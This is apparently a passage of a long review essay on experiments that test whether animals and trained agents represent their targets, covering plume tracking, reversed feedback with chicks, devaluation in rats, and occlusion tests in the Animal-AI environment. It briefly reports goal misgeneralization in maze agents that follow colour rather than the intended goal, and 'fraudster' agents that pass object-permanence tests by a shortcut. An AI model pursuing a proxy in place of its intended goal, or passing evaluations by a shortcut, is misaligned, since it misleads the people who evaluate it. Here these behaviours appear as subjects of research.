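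In one study, researchers trained small neural networks on either a smooth or a broken plume to judge, from the readings of two simulated antennae, which side the centreline was on. They tested them on artificial signals that contained only a gradient or only motion. Among the larger networks, those trained on the smooth plume responded more to gradients, and those trained on the broken plume responded more to motion. However, a simpler network trained on the smooth plume also responded strongly to pure motion, even though motion had been a poor guide during its training. The response came from a slight timing difference between the filters for its two antennae, and it disappeared when the researchers made the filters match. A response to an isolated cue therefore doesn't prove that the cue was useful in training.

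Brudner and colleagues also put the larger networks into simulated flies that otherwise navigated by wind and the timing of odour, and ran each combination 10,000 times. A network raised the success rate by about a tenth of its original level in the plume it was trained on, but in the other plume it made the fly less successful than a fly that made no comparison between antennae.

For real flies, the researchers projected the recorded plumes as moving patterns of light onto an arena with a steady air current. Real plumes move with the air, so flies outdoors might detect a plume's motion from the wind, but here the air current was the same in both conditions. When a fly faced upwind, the gradient just before a turn helped predict the turn's direction in the smooth plume, but motion did not. The opposite was true in the broken plume. Both effects were small.

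Brudner and colleagues tested whether a single rule could explain the flies' behaviour by simulating agents that always used the same weighted sum of the two cues, each averaged over time. The gradient predicted these agents' turns better in the smooth plume than in the broken one, and the reverse was true of motion, even though the rule never changed. The flies could therefore show this pattern without recognising which plume they are in and choosing a rule to suit it.

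### Trained networks and false gradients

Most of the memoryless networks that Tovey and colleagues trained make their swimmer move forward when the signal rises and rotate when it falls. Each network always rotates its swimmer in the same direction, so a short hand-written rule describes its policy almost completely. A few tiny swimmers learned stranger rules, such as swimming only when the level fell and otherwise letting the fluid move them.

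In *Learning optimal integration of spatial and temporal information in noisy chemotaxis*, Alonso and Kirkegaard (2024) trained networks to control a simulated cell, a disc with five sensors around its edge. The cell was rewarded for reaching the source quickly, not for rising readings. A "spatial" network received all five current readings but had no memory, a "temporal" network had a recurrent memory but received only the average of the five readings, and a "combined" network had both the separate readings and the memory. Each network's score was the time a straight path would have taken divided by the time the cell took, averaged over 65,536 runs. A cell that moved blindly scored about 0.02. For cells with a radius of about 2 micrometres, the spatial and temporal networks did about equally well and the combined network did better.

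They then tried to match the combined network with hand-written rules. The simplest turns the cell towards the side with the stronger readings, up to a maximum angle. A better version averages each sensor's readings over recent time, rotating the stored readings whenever the cell turns so that "left" in memory still matches "left" now. With a suitable averaging time, this rule beat both the spatial and the temporal networks. Other attempts switched from the temporal network to the spatial one at a certain concentration, or varied the averaging time with the concentration. None reached the combined network's score.

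The gap shows that the combined network does something these rules omit, but it doesn't show that the network estimates where the source is. Alonso and Kirkegaard measured how much each input contributed to the cell's steering and found that memory contributed less as the cell approached the source, where the readings are clearer. Relying less on memory when readings are clearer is sensible whether or not the network estimates the source's position.

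If an experimenter silences the real source before a run begins and places an identical false one elsewhere, every reading has the same probability as it would if the real source were at the new location. The networks have no other information about the source, so each would head for the false one as it would for a real one, even if it stores a detailed estimate of the source's position. For agents like these, a false source present from the start therefore cannot distinguish between any of the hypotheses.

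If the real source stays on, the outcome depends on distance and strength. In Tovey's simulations, the chemical's level is 1 divided by the distance to the source. Put a false source *k* times as strong at a distance *D* from the real one. On the straight line between them, at a distance *x* from the real source, the level is

1/x + k/(D − x)

and it rises towards the false source wherever

x > D / (1 + √k)

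If the sources are 90 micrometres apart and the false one is four times as strong, the dividing point is 30 micrometres from the real source. Ignoring the jostling of the fluid, a swimmer that starts on the line between them, 40 micrometres from the real source, and moves forward only when the level rises will go to the false source, even though the real one is closer.

Moving the source during a run is more informative, because the agent's memory then conflicts with its current readings. For example, the hand-written rule averages readings over the past *T* seconds. If the source jumps from straight ahead of the cell to an equal distance straight behind it, then after *t* seconds the average contains *T* − *t* seconds of readings that favour the front and *t* seconds that favour the back. If the differences across the cell are equally strong, they cancel when *t* = *T*/2. With a window of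 four seconds and Alonso and Kirkegaard's swimming speed of 5 micrometres per second, the cell would continue for two seconds, or 10 micrometres, before turning round. Under the memoryless version of the rule, it would turn at once. The delay would therefore be evidence of memory, but only of past readings. If the signal then disappeared from both places, the rule could not bring the cell back to either.

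Pramanik, Mishra and Chatterjee (2026), in *Autotaxis of a Run-and-Tumble Agent via Reinforcement Learning*, studied something close to a false gradient. Their agent moves around a ring and releases the same chemical that it follows. Like the researchers' earlier agent, it uses a table of four numbers instead of a neural network, and it keeps learning as it moves. When the chemical started out evenly spread, the agent's own secretion built up a peak around its starting point, and over a long time the agent was most often where the chemical was most concentrated. When peaks already existed, the agent could strengthen whichever one it was visiting and stay trapped there for a long time. A peak that the agent makes itself marks only where the agent has been. The researchers still count time near a peak as good performance, so an agent can score well by following a useless signal.

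Neither Tovey and colleagues nor Alonso and Kirkegaard report a false-source test among their main results, and it is unclear whether anyone has published one for a neural network trained to climb a chemical gradient. The test would be easy to run, since the experimenter only has to move the source in a simulation.

### Colour against shape in a maze

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test on an agent that sees its surroundings as an image. They trained it to reach a yellow line in randomly generated mazes. During training, going to the yellow object and going to the line always required the same moves. When they then offered the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it generally went to the gem. It seemed to have learned the colour of its goal rather than its shape.

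Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined this result on a much larger scale, training more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and testing them over more than 10 million episodes. They concluded that the agents were detecting the goal through one particular colour channel, meaning the red, green or blue values of the image.

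The green channel is a narrower feature than "yellow". Yellow on a screen mixes red and green, while pure red contains no green, so an agent that finds its goal through the green channel will go to a yellow gem and overlook a pure red line. It should also approach a pure green object, which an agent that had learned "yellow" would have less reason to do. The original choice between two objects couldn't tell these agents apart, but testing more colours, including green, could.

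Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found that agents could prefer different objects when only the random seed changed (the number that sets the starting weights and the other chance elements of training). Some seeds produced agents that behaved very differently from the rest with unfamiliar objects. Training rewarded all the agents for reaching the same yellow line but did not determine which feature they followed, so that depended partly on chance. A swap test on one agent therefore identifies only the feature that agent follows.

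### Why a fooled agent may still represent its target

Suppose one maze agent keeps an internal estimate of the goal's position and sets it using the green channel, while another has no such estimate and moves towards whatever is greenest. Both go to the gem when offered the yellow gem and the red line. The first agent still has its estimate, but the swap has made it wrong. An internal state that stands for the target's position should be wrong when the information that sets it is misleading. Philosophers call this misrepresentation, and many think a state must be capable of it to represent anything.

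Resisting a false cue does not prove that an agent represents its goal. Adler's bacteria ignored pyruvate because they lacked an effective way to detect it, and an agent that follows shape alone would pass every test in which only the colour is false.

Spoofing is mainly used to identify the feature that controls approach, which researchers need to know for other experiments. A researcher who believes that a maze agent follows shape might cover the line's outline partway through a run but leave a yellow patch visible. If the agent was actually following colour and continued to the patch, it would appear to remember its goal even though its cue was still visible. Experiments on flies avoid this problem by using virtual plumes, which the experimenter can switch off completely.

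## Reversing, omitting and devaluing the outcome of approach

An experimenter can leave the cue accurate, unlike in cue-spoofing, and change what approaching the target achieves. In a reversal, approaching the target drives it away and retreating brings it closer. On an omission schedule, food arrives only if the animal doesn't approach. In devaluation, approach still brings the food, but the experimenter has made it unwanted. Psychologists use these designs to test whether an animal approaches because of what approach brings, which is separate from whether it knows where the target is.

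### A food cup that runs away

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested 40 hungry cockerel chicks in a straight alley with a food cup that moved when they did. Photocells followed the chick's shadow, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. For 20 chicks the cup moved twice as far as the chick, and for the other 20 it moved half as far. If the cup starts at a distance *d* and the chick walks a distance *x* towards it, the new distance is

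d + (m − 1)x

where *m* is how far the cup moves for each centimetre the chick moves. When *m* is ½, the gap shrinks by half a centimetre for every centimetre walked, so the chick arrives after walking 2*d*. When *m* is 2, the gap grows by as much as the chick walks. The chick can then reach the cup only by walking away from it, and the cup catches up after a distance *d*.

For half of each group, only the cup moved. For the rest, Hershberger fixed the cup to a box that surrounded the chick, so everything the chick could see moved with the cup. He began training the chicks to eat from the cup when they were four days old. They lived in small cages that were lit for only five minutes of every hour, so they had walked very little.

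Each chick then had ten trials a day for ten days, with one minute per trial to reach the cup. The first trials began 7.6 cm from the cup. After four successes in a row, a chick started farther away, up to 53.3 cm from the place where it and the cup would meet. On the last day, Hershberger switched off the tracking and gave every chick ten more trials with a stationary cup.

| What moved, and how far | Successful trials over ten days | Successful trials with a still cup |
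|---|---|---|
| Everything visible, twice as far as the chick | 22% | 97% |
| Cup alone, twice as far | 35% | 100% |
| Everything visible, half as far | 94% | 96% |
| Cup alone, half as far | 99% | 100% |

The last row leaves out one chick, which died on the sixth test day. Every chick in the reversed groups did worse than every chick in the matching control group. The trials with a still cup show that the reversed chicks were hungry and could walk to food. The controls also faced a moving cup, so the strangeness of the movement alone doesn't explain the failures.

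Half of the chicks in the reversed box never managed four successes in a row, even from 7.6 cm. Some chased the cup until the box hit a switch at the end of the alley, which turned off the light. Hershberger put them back at the start, and they chased the cup again, up to five times in one trial.

When only the cup moved, nearly all the reversed chicks mastered the longest distance and then got worse. They had learned to walk to a piece of glitter tape that marked the meeting place, turn round and eat. With practice they began to turn too early, and once they faced the cup they chased it.

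### Two readings of the chicks

Hershberger took the result as support for W. T. Powers's theory that animals act to control what they perceive. On this view, the chick selects what it wants to see, a cup growing larger, and a feedback loop drives its muscles to reduce the difference between that and what it sees. Walking forward normally reduces the difference, but in the reversed alley it increases it, so the loop keeps driving the chick forward. The chick thus has an intention but cannot choose the movements that would fulfil it.

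One exceptional chick, No. 3, fits this account. In the reversed box, he faced the side wall and sidestepped to his left until the glitter tape was straight ahead, then lowered his head and ate. He succeeded in 54 of his last 60 trials. When he lowered his head too early or too late, he chased the cup away like the others. Hershberger concluded that the chick did well by ignoring the cup, as a typist can ignore wrongly labelled keys.

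The theory is hard to refute with this design because Hershberger grants that Powers's loops can reorganise themselves after a reversal, given enough time. The theory would therefore be compatible with the results whether or not the chicks eventually adapt. The experiment supports the narrower claim that reversing the feedback disables most inexperienced chicks for at least a hundred trials.

In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), a reply to critics, Heyes and Dickinson restate the standard they proposed in 1990. An action warrants an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires only if experiments show that it comes from a belief about what the action causes and a desire for that result, and that the two combine rationally. A later chapter, *Actions and Habits* (2018), calls these the belief criterion and the desire criterion. Experimenters can test the first by changing what the action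 causes and the second by changing the value of the outcome.

The chicks' approach fails the belief criterion. If they had approached because they believed it would get them food, a hundred trials should have given them reason to stop. *Motivational Mechanisms and Outcome Expectancies Underlying the Approach Bias toward Addictive Substances* describes Pavlovian learning, which might have kept them approaching. In Pavlovian learning, an animal learns that one thing signals another, such as a cup signalling food, and the signal comes to attract the animal regardless of what approaching it achieves. In instrumental learning, by contrast, the animal learns what its own actions lead to. To eat, the chicks had to overcome the Pavlovian attraction.

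So Hershberger attributes an intention to the chicks, and Heyes and Dickinson decline to, on the same data. Hershberger looks for a state that the animal's behaviour normally tends to bring about. Heyes and Dickinson also require the animal to take account of what its behaviour does. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) describes belief-like representations as defining which states of the world are most probable, and desire-like ones as defining which are most valuable. Hershberger's intended perception is a candidate for the desire-like kind, but it contains nothing about which movements lead where.

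Neither reading settles whether a chick has a target estimate. The chick could see the cup whenever the light was on, so it didn't need to store the cup's position. It might also have known exactly where the cup was and still failed, because it always walked towards what it wanted. Heyes and Dickinson's criterion concerns a belief about the effects of an action, not about the location of a target.

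### The reversal on the line

The tracker on the line can pass the reversal test, which most of the chicks failed, without any beliefs. It starts at position 8, heading right, with the target at 14, and the target moves two steps in the same direction for each step the tracker takes. When the tracker steps to 9, the target moves to 16 and the reading falls from 70 to 65. The tracker reverses because the second reading is lower than the first. The reading is 70 again at 8 and 75 at 7, and the tracker keeps going left until it meets the target at position 2.

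The estimator does worse. It has the target's side built in, so when the reading falls to 65, it computes that the target is now seven steps to the right and continues right, following the target until the line ends. Its estimate of the target's position is correct after every reading, but its assumption about the effect of walking is wrong.

Most of the swimmers that Tovey and colleagues trained should pass the reversal test too, because their networks receive only the change in the chemical's level. If the source moved in the same direction as the swimmer and twice as far, counting any drift in the swimmer's movement, swimming away would raise the level exactly as swimming closer does in an ordinary dish, so the network could not detect the difference. But a simulated cell that compares readings on its two sides at the same moment, and turns towards the stronger, would chase the source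 as the chicks chased the cup. The reversal separates agents that compare readings over time from those that compare them over space, and an agent can do either without estimating where the target is.

An experimenter could show that an agent has learned what its steps now do by combining the reversal with removal of the cue. Suppose the agent has practised with the reversed target, has walked left to 7, and reads 75 when the signal goes off. The target is then five steps to its right. An estimator that had learned the new rule would walk five more steps left and stop at 2. The tracker would wander near 7, and the memory agent would run ten steps left to −3.

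### Allen and Bekoff's objections, and a pigeon

Heyes and Dickinson's reply sets out several objections to their standard from the philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff. One was that no experiment tests a belief in isolation, because a defender can always blame an unwelcome result on some other assumption. Heyes and Dickinson agree, and never supposed that one experiment could decide the matter. They accept that unchanged behaviour may mean only that the experimenter changed the wrong thing.

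They worry more that explanations in terms of belief are too hard to rule out, since one can be given even for a sunflower turning to the light. They argue that nobody can credibly treat beliefs and desires as real states of an animal until scientists and philosophers can specify when such an explanation is unacceptable.

Allen and Bekoff also thought that the standard neglected evolution and natural surroundings. Bekoff (1995) explains in *Cognitive Ethology and the Explanation of Nonhuman Animal Behavior* that ethologists prefer to study animals in conditions close to those in which their behaviour evolved. An experiment in which food retreats at twice a chick's speed departs from those conditions, since food in a farmyard doesn't do this. Heyes and Dickinson answer that evolution makes behaviour look rational in natural conditions whether or not the animal reasons, so only unnatural conditions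 can show whether it does.

Allen (1995), in *Intentionality*, would also put the experiments before the definition. He points out that chemists would have gone wrong if they had defined gold by its colour and hardness before anyone understood atoms. The warning is fair for the word "intentional", but it doesn't change how sensitive the chicks' approach is to its effects.

Allen and Bekoff raised a more specific objection, suggesting that if approaching brought food about 30% of the time, that might have been enough to sustain the chicks' belief that it works. The geometry of the alley counts against this, because a chick in the reversed groups could close the gap only by walking away, and so should have learned from most of its meals to retreat. However, Hershberger also saw chicks snatch a beakful as the cup receded, and each chick ate from a still cup in its daily training trial. A chick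 that didn't distinguish the still cup from the receding one would have had some evidence that approaching works.

Heyes and Dickinson reply with the case of a pigeon on an omission schedule, in which any peck cancelled the food on that trial. The pigeon had already learned that a small visual stimulus signalled food, and it pecked at the stimulus whenever it appeared. Under the schedule, the pecking died out because the stimulus no longer led to food. The food then returned, and the pecking started again. Their graph shows two full cycles in 40 trials. If occasional rewards for pecking had been sustaining a belief that pecking works, food that arrived without pecking should have weakened the belief, but it restored the pecking.

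A simple calculation shows how this can happen without any record of what pecking causes. Let V be how strongly the stimulus predicts food, starting at 1, and after each trial change it by the rule

V ← V + 0.1 × (r − V)

where *r* is 1 if food came and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the bird stops pecking when V falls below 0.3 and resumes when V rises above 0.7. It pecks for 12 trials, holds back for 9, pecks for 9 and holds back for 9, which makes two cycles in 39 trials. The learning rate and thresholds are arbitrary, so the resemblance to the real pigeon is no evidence for this particular rule.

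A learner that stores a separate value for each action would instead stop pecking permanently, apart from occasional exploratory pecks, because its value for pecking would fall towards 0 and its value for holding back would rise towards 1. Omission is therefore a good way to distinguish a response to a signal's value from a choice between actions.

It is less clear that the pigeon was irrational, as Heyes and Dickinson say. A bird that mistakenly believed the food supply came and went by itself might sensibly resume pecking when the food returned. But it would still fail the belief criterion, because it would not have noticed what its own pecks do.

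Allen and Bekoff's remaining objection was that a belief might affect behaviour without means-end reasoning, as a predator's "search image" or a bee's "cognitive map" might. Heyes and Dickinson ask how anyone could then tell such behaviour from behaviour that involves no belief. That is hard to answer for a bee, but researchers who study a neural network can at least edit the supposed map and see whether the network's route changes to match.

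### When the outcome loses its worth

*Predictive representations* (2024) describes the usual devaluation experiment. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then feeds the rat until it is full and counts its presses while the lever delivers nothing. If the lever still delivered food, the rat could learn during the test that pressing now brings something it doesn't want. Without food, an early drop in pressing suggests that the rat has combined its existing knowledge that pressing brings this food with its knowledge that it no longer wants it.

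Other experimenters devalue a food by following it with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the animal ill. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) reports that extensively trained animals often keep performing the action after such a devaluation, which psychologists call a habit. When researchers disrupted the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region, the actions stayed sensitive to devaluation. The same animal might therefore pass the test early in training and fail it later, so a result applies only to one behaviour at one stage of learning.

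A behavior can also meet one of the two criteria without meeting the other. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, compares how rats approach the place where food arrives with how they press a lever for it. The rats keep approaching even when approaching cancels the food, but they press less when pressing stops bringing food. After the experimenter pairs sugar with nausea, they approach less at once, yet they keep pressing until they have tasted the sugar again. Approach is therefore sensitive to the food's value but not to the effect of approaching. If an agent stops approaching a devalued target, this does not show that it believed approaching would bring the target.

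The delay in lever pressing also explains why a shift from hunger to thirst can mislead an experimenter. Suppose a hungry rat has learned to press for sugar solution and is then made thirsty. Experiments by Dickinson and Dawson showed that this shift changes rats' pressing only if they have previously consumed the solution and food pellets while thirsty. Without that experience, a rat has had no chance to learn what each is worth when it is thirsty, so the shift changes its bodily need but not its desire. Heyes and Dickinson explain that an experimenter who sees no change in pressing would therefore be wrong to conclude that the pressing doesn't depend on a desire.

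Devaluation can also be incomplete. Mahlberg, Seabrooke and Weidemann (2021), in *Human appetitive Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer*, note that someone may still desire a devalued outcome because it remains valuable in some other way.

### What failure means in a trained policy

Hershberger's chicks could learn throughout the experiment, which most trained policies cannot, so a failure means something different for them.

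A frozen policy without memory cannot respond to the loss of a reward that it doesn't observe. A maze agent with such a policy will still go to the cheese after the experimenter stops rewarding it for doing so, even if it has an elaborate internal goal state, so the test is unnecessary.

Reversal is a little more informative, because the cheese's movement appears in the picture. An agent that always steps towards the cheese will chase it, which shows what rule training produced. The experimenter has to end the trial when the cheese reaches a wall, as Hershberger's switch did at the end of the alley, or the agent will catch it there and appear to have adapted.

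Devaluation can properly test a frozen policy when its observations include the outcome's worth, for example through a meter that shows whether the agent is hungry or thirsty. Even then, the agent might have learned one reaction for each meter reading. To rule this out, the experimenter could train it in two kinds of room. In the first, it would learn to take visible food when hungry and visible water when thirsty. In the second, the meter would stay neutral while the agent learned which of two doors leads to food and which to water. The test would then set the meter to "thirsty" in front of the doors for the first time. An agent that reliably chose the water door across many such tests would be combining what it learned about the doors with what it learned about the meter.

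A recurrent policy with fixed weights can still adapt within an episode through its hidden state, but it can respond to a lost reward only if its inputs reveal the loss. If they do, and training included episodes in which the outcome changed, failure is evidence that the policy doesn't use that information. If the outcome never changed in training, training didn't reward detecting a change, and the network could fail even with a good estimate of where the target is. Success is also ambiguous, because a policy that learned "after an unrewarded approach, do the opposite" would pass a reversal resembling those in its training. The test should therefore use a kind of change that training left out.

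A policy still in training is the closest match to the chicks, and the speed of its recovery matters. Many reinforcement learning methods are "model-free": they store how good an action has been without storing what it leads to. If such an agent values approach at 1 and an alternative at 0.5, and each visit to the worthless target moves its value for approach a tenth of the way to 0, it needs seven visits before it prefers the alternative. Discovering elsewhere that the cheese is worthless doesn't help it, because its value for approach stays at 1. A "model-based" agent, which stores what approach leads to and how much that is worth, can use this discovery to choose the alternative on its first trial. Experimenters should therefore look at the first trial after the change, before new learning affects the agent's choice. They can also save a copy of the network beforehand and repeat that trial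 as often as necessary, which was impossible with the chicks.

Some trained agents already have components suited to these tests. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) describes a navigation agent in which Pavlovian values, learned from cues, bias the choices of an instrumental learner. An omission schedule would put the two in conflict. The recurrent agent in *Habits and goals in synergy* (2023) learned by trial and error to escape a maze with two exits. When it acts from habit, random noise in an internal variable called its "intention" determines, within the first few steps, which exit it takes. If the experimenter made one exit worthless without retraining the agent or giving it any sign of the change, the noise would still determine the exit as before, and the "intention" would not reflect the exits' new values.

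*Intentional policy graphs* attributes desires to artificial agents based on their observed behaviour. An observer proposes a desire, such as serving soup in a cooking game, defines it as performing a certain action in certain situations, and checks whether the agent behaves that way. This can help people understand or predict an agent. But a habit of serving soup would satisfy the definition just as well as a desire to have it served, and the two would lead to different behaviour only if serving soup stopped being worthwhile.

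Anyone who devalues a target also has to check what else the agent gains by reaching it. Suppose a maze agent loses 0.01 points per step, an episode lasts at most 100 steps, and reaching the cheese ends it early. If the cheese is 20 steps away and worth nothing, the agent loses 0.2 points by going there and 1 point by staying away, so an agent that perfectly understood the consequences would still go to the cheese.

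## Removing or hiding the cue during an episode

When an experimenter hides the cue partway through an approach, a pure signal tracker should lose its way, as the tracker on the line did. A real agent may keep approaching a hidden target for reasons unrelated to a target estimate, so the experimenter has to rule these out first.

### Controls for a hidden cue

The cue must be completely gone. A ball behind a wall may still show above it, and a steady wind still points to an odour source after the smell has stopped. To check whether the agent can still sense the target, the experimenter can move it to a second hiding place once it is out of sight. An agent that goes to the new place more often than chance must be sensing the target. In all other trials the target should stay where it was, because otherwise an agent with an accurate memory would arrive at an empty spot and count as a failure.

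Momentum can also carry a moving agent to the target. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated animal laboratory where the experimenter can freeze the agent while a reward drops behind a wall, so that the agent starts from rest. The agent may still be facing the target and could then reach it by walking straight ahead. To prevent this, the experimenter can turn the agent before releasing it, or place an obstacle so that it must first walk away from the target.

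A policy that relies on timing is harder to notice. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that finds a reward behind a wall on its left only because training rewarded it for going forwards some number of steps and then turning left. Varying the reward's side, its distance and the delay before release would expose this.

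With a recurrent network, the experimenter can also reset the hidden state when the cue disappears, without changing the agent's position, speed or heading. If the agent still reaches the target as often as before, its body or its surroundings must be guiding it. If it does worse, the hidden state probably helped, though it may have held only a direction or a step count. The reset may also disrupt the network in other ways, since the network wasn't trained with blank states halfway through an episode.

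### Policies that see the whole scene

A policy that sees the whole scene at every step may fail an occlusion test because it never needed memory during training. When each observation contains the complete situation, the best action depends on that observation alone, as Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*. Training therefore doesn't reward a network for storing the position of something it can always see.

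Suppose a memoryless policy receives a picture of a whole maze, and the experimenter erases the cheese when the agent reaches a fork. The cheese was down the left branch in one maze and down the right in an otherwise identical one. The two pictures are now the same, so the policy goes left with the same probability *p* in both. It chooses correctly with probability *p* in the first maze and 1 − *p* in the second, so its average accuracy is ½ whatever *p* is. This would be true even if the network had represented the cheese's position in detail before the erasure. The failure shows that the policy has no memory, and researchers would have to edit the network's activity to find out what it represents while the cheese is visible.

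The same policy might appear to pass if the experimenter erased the cheese from the picture after the agent had passed the fork. The agent's position would then show which branch it had chosen, and a habit of walking to the end of the current corridor would take it to the cheese. Moving the agent back to the fork removes this information.

A recurrent policy trained with a full view could fail for the same reason. As with changed outcomes, a fair test needs an agent whose training included targets hidden in different ways from those used in the test.

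### Networks that track odour plumes

In turbulent air, an odour cue keeps disappearing on its own. In *Emergent behavior and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking turbulent plumes*, Singh, van Breugel and colleagues (2021) trained recurrent networks to find the source of a simulated plume. The network received the wind's velocity along two directions relative to the agent's heading, and the odour concentration at the agent's position. It then chose how far to turn and how fast to move, 25 times a second for up to 12 seconds. Training gave a large reward for reaching the source and small rewards for getting closer, and penalised taking a long time or straying far from the plume. The researchers trained 14 networks from different starting weights and analysed the best five.

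The agents' behaviour depended mainly on how long ago they had last detected the odour. While detections came less than half a second apart, an agent moved quickly towards the source, either straight through the plume or weaving along its edge. About half a second after losing the plume, it made large, irregular movements, usually across the wind, as real flies do. After more than about a second, it spiralled or snaked, often drifting slowly in an arbitrary direction.

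An agent guided by a stored source position should search around it, so the arbitrary drift is evidence against a lasting target estimate. This evidence is weak, however, because the experimenters did not choose when the odour disappeared. The agents lost the plume through their own movements or changes in the wind, perhaps when any estimate they had was already poor.

Singh and colleagues found four variables in the networks' hidden states:

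- the agent's heading relative to the ground;
- the time since it last detected the odour;
- a running average of the concentration, over about 0.3 seconds;
- a running average of how often it had met the odour, over about 1.9 seconds.

The networks encoded average concentration more clearly than average encounters, with R² values of 0.91 and 0.59 (1 is a perfect fit). Adding the four variables to the current readings made a separate model 10–18% more accurate at predicting the agent's actions. The time since the last detection was always one of the two most useful inputs.

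None of the four variables is the position of the source. Together they describe signal tracking with memory, and Singh and colleagues contrast their networks with infotaxis, a search method whose agent stores the probability that the source is at each point in the arena. But Singh and colleagues also note that other variables might explain the agents' decisions better, so a rough estimate of the source's position could exist alongside the four. One could test for this by training a probe to read the source's position from the hidden state after the odour has gone, and comparing it with a probe that receives only the four variables and the current wind. The comparison would need a wind that changes direction, because in a steady wind the source is roughly upwind anyway.

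Singh and colleagues tested changing winds with the odour present. After the wind turned by 45°, successful agents travelled at about 45° to the new wind, along the centreline of the nearby plume. An agent can take this course by following the plume's edge, because odour released before the turn still lies in a line parallel to the old wind. The course therefore doesn't show that the agents were ignoring the wind and heading for a remembered source. The turn bends the plume, and an agent that knew the source's position could cut across the bend.

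A stronger test would switch off the odour and turn the wind by 45° at the same moment. If the source is 4 metres away, directly upwind before the turn, an agent that then goes straight upwind will pass no closer to it than

4 × sin 45° ≈ 2.8 metres

An agent that has stored either the old direction or the source's position would head for the source. Where it stopped and began to search would help show which of the two it had stored.

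To find out how much memory the task needs, Singh and colleagues compared the recurrent networks with memoryless ones that received the last 2 to 12 sets of readings. The recurrent networks generally did better, especially when the wind shifted, and the memoryless networks coped better with shifting winds when they had a longer history. The researchers also estimated how quickly past inputs faded from the recurrent networks. If a component of the hidden state keeps a fraction λ of its value at each step, its timescale in steps is

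τ = 1 / |ln λ|

A component that keeps 92% of its value per step has a timescale of about 12 steps, or half a second. Most of the timescales were no longer than this, though the longest in one agent was 56.5 steps, or 2.3 seconds. Singh and colleagues conclude that reflexes and less than half a second of memory may be enough in a steady wind, while shifting winds require longer memory. This longer memory need not include a map.

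### Hidden rewards in the Animal-AI environment

Object permanence is the understanding that objects continue to exist when out of sight. Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested for it with three tasks from a battery that Voudouris, Donnelly and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Evaluating object permanence in embodied agents using the animal-AI environment*.

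In the cup task, a reward falls into one of three walled areas, and the agent must choose a ramp to reach it. The agent can't leave the area it enters, so it can't search all three. In the grid task, the reward falls into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor. In the chick task, modelled on an experiment with young chicks, the experimenter freezes the agent while a reward rolls from the centre towards one side and disappears behind a wall. In some versions, the lights go out while the reward is midway between the two sides. When they come back on, the agent has to work out where the reward went from the reward's earlier movement, or from the fact that only one wall could hide it. Each task also has control versions that keep the reward visible, for example with transparent walls or shallow holes.

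The researchers trained ten agents on different mixtures of tasks, five with PPO, which adjusts the policy directly, and five with Dreamer-v3, which also learns a model that predicts what will happen next. They compared these agents with 30 children aged four to seven, agents that acted at random, and a hand-written agent with no memory that approached visible rewards, avoided danger zones and walked around walls. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed by the children, the comparison agents and three of the ten trained agents.

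| | Cup, visible | Cup, hidden | Grid, visible | Grid, hidden | Chick, visible | Chick, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 47 | 61 | 71 | 69 | 71 | 68 |
| Hand-written agent without memory | 42 | 11 | 58 | 4 | 68 | 49 |
| Dreamer-v3, trained with visible rewards | 1 | 0 | 70 | 6 | 41 | 21 |
| Dreamer-v3, trained with some hidden rewards | 6 | 7 | 21 | 6 | 27 | 25 |
| PPO, trained with visible rewards | 6 | 0 | 37 | 0 | 12 | 2 |
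| Random agents | 13 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 3 |

The grid task gives the clearest result. The Dreamer agent trained with visible rewards succeeded 70% of the time when it could see the reward, about as well as the children, so it could cross the arena and drop into the right hole. When the holes hid the reward, its success rate fell to 6%. The cup task is much weaker evidence about memory, because the same agent passed only 1% of the versions with a visible reward.

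In the chick task, the agent without memory passed 49% of the hidden versions, about twice as many as the best Dreamer agent. It could evidently come across many of the rewards by walking around walls. The Dreamer agent trained with some hidden rewards did almost equally well whether or not it could see the reward, but its 25% pass rate isn't evidence of object permanence, because the agent without memory did better.

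No PPO agent passed more than 5% of the hidden versions of any task. Voudouris and colleagues limit their conclusion to the settings they used and to training of at most 10 million steps.

### Agents that return to the last place they saw the reward

Even a high score on these tasks might not show that an agent tracks hidden objects. Burden and colleagues split into two teams. One invented 30 agents by specifying how likely each was to pass each kind of task, then generated their results. The other tried to infer each agent's abilities from the results alone, using a statistical model of the abilities each task required, and described about three-quarters of the agents correctly.

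Two of the invented agents were "fraudsters" that always went to where they had last seen the reward. They passed 95% of the tasks in which this rule worked. When the rule did not work, one failed every task and the other passed 25%. The second team concluded that both fraudsters had object permanence.

The mix of tasks helps explain the mistake. The battery included 359 cup tasks, 191 grid tasks and 36 chick tasks with hidden rewards, and the rule fails only in some of the chick tasks. A fraudster that failed all 36 would still pass about 89% of the tasks with hidden rewards. If an agent that tracked the reward passed 95% of the tasks in which the rule fails, compared with 25% for the more successful fraudster, three independent passes on those tasks would favour tracking by (0.95 / 0.25)³, or about 55 to 1.

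Voudouris and colleagues point out that another simple rule, going behind the largest wall, works in many chick tasks but not in the cup or grid tasks, so they use both kinds. An agent that combined the rules by going behind the largest wall only after the lights had gone out could still pass many tasks of both kinds.

"Fraudster" is a harsh name if the question is whether an agent has a target estimate. To reach the last place it saw a reward after a detour, an agent generally has to store that place and allow for its own movements. For a stationary target, this is a simple target estimate. Fraudsters can't revise the estimate when the target moves while hidden, so only hidden movement can distinguish them from agents that track the object.

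### Chicks raised in an unnatural world

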